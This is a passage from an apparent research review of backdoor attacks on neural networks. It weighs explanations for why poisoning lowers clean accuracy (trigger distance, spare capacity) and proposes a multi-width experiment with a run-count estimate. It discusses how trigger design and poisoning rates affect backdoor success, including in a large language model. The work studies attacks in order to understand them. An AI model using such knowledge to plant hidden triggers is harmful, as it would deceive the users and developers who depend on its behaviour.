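The classifier has the same number of weights in every row. As the trigger comes to resemble the feature that identifies the correct class, the backdoor fails and the loss of clean accuracy grows twentyfold. If the trigger points towards the attacker's class instead, even a clean classifier assigns triggered inputs to that class, so the attacker does not need to poison the training data.

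Their neural-network experiments also suggest that the number of weights alone doesn't determine how strong a trigger must be. They trained the same network with its internal features either free to change or almost fixed. At every poisoning rate, a weaker trigger was enough when the features could change, although the number of weights was the same.

### The experiment that is missing

The distance explanation has the most direct support, because changing only the trigger changed the drop in clean accuracy. The spare-capacity explanation has weaker direct support. Pruning experiments show that some networks have unused neurons, and experiments with strong penalties show that some simple models can do without the complexity a backdoor needs. But none of these experiments shows clean accuracy falling further as a network gets smaller while the backdoor keeps working.

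The evidence on simple rules is mixed. Networks often learn strong triggers quickly, but learning a whole news-sorting task reduced a large language model's clean-task accuracy no more than learning a fixed sentence did. Coarse tests clearly miss some losses, since Abad and colleagues found small, steady ones once they averaged five runs. But coarse tests don't explain everything, because a loss of half a point or more was unlikely in Schneider and colleagues' twelve networks, even with 1,000 triggers.

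*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) has nearly the design needed to test the spare-capacity explanation. It put 18 backdoors into a wide and a compact CIFAR-10 network and trained clean networks of both kinds for comparison. But without a backdoor, the compact network reached about 91% accuracy and the wide one 92%, so the compact network was hardly short of capacity for its main task.

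A better test would use one architecture at perhaps five widths, from too narrow for the main task to much wider than necessary. At each width, researchers would train clean networks and backdoored ones, using four triggers that differ in complexity and in how closely they resemble clean pictures. They would adjust the poisoning rate until all the backdoors worked equally well. They would also train networks on the same number of clean examples as the backdoored networks, but with no poison, to control for the reduction in clean data.

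The number of runs depends on the smallest drop worth detecting. With Jordan's spread of 0.15 points between training runs, detecting a 0.1-point drop four times out of five would take

n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.1)² ≈ 35

runs of each kind. Five widths with four triggers and one clean baseline make 25 combinations, or about 875 runs, plus those for the extra controls and for adjusting the poisoning rates. Narrow networks may vary more and need further runs. Jordan's study took far more runs than this, so the experiment is affordable for small image classifiers. For language models it would be far more expensive, although a small model trained on a very large amount of text is where a shortage of capacity seems most likely.
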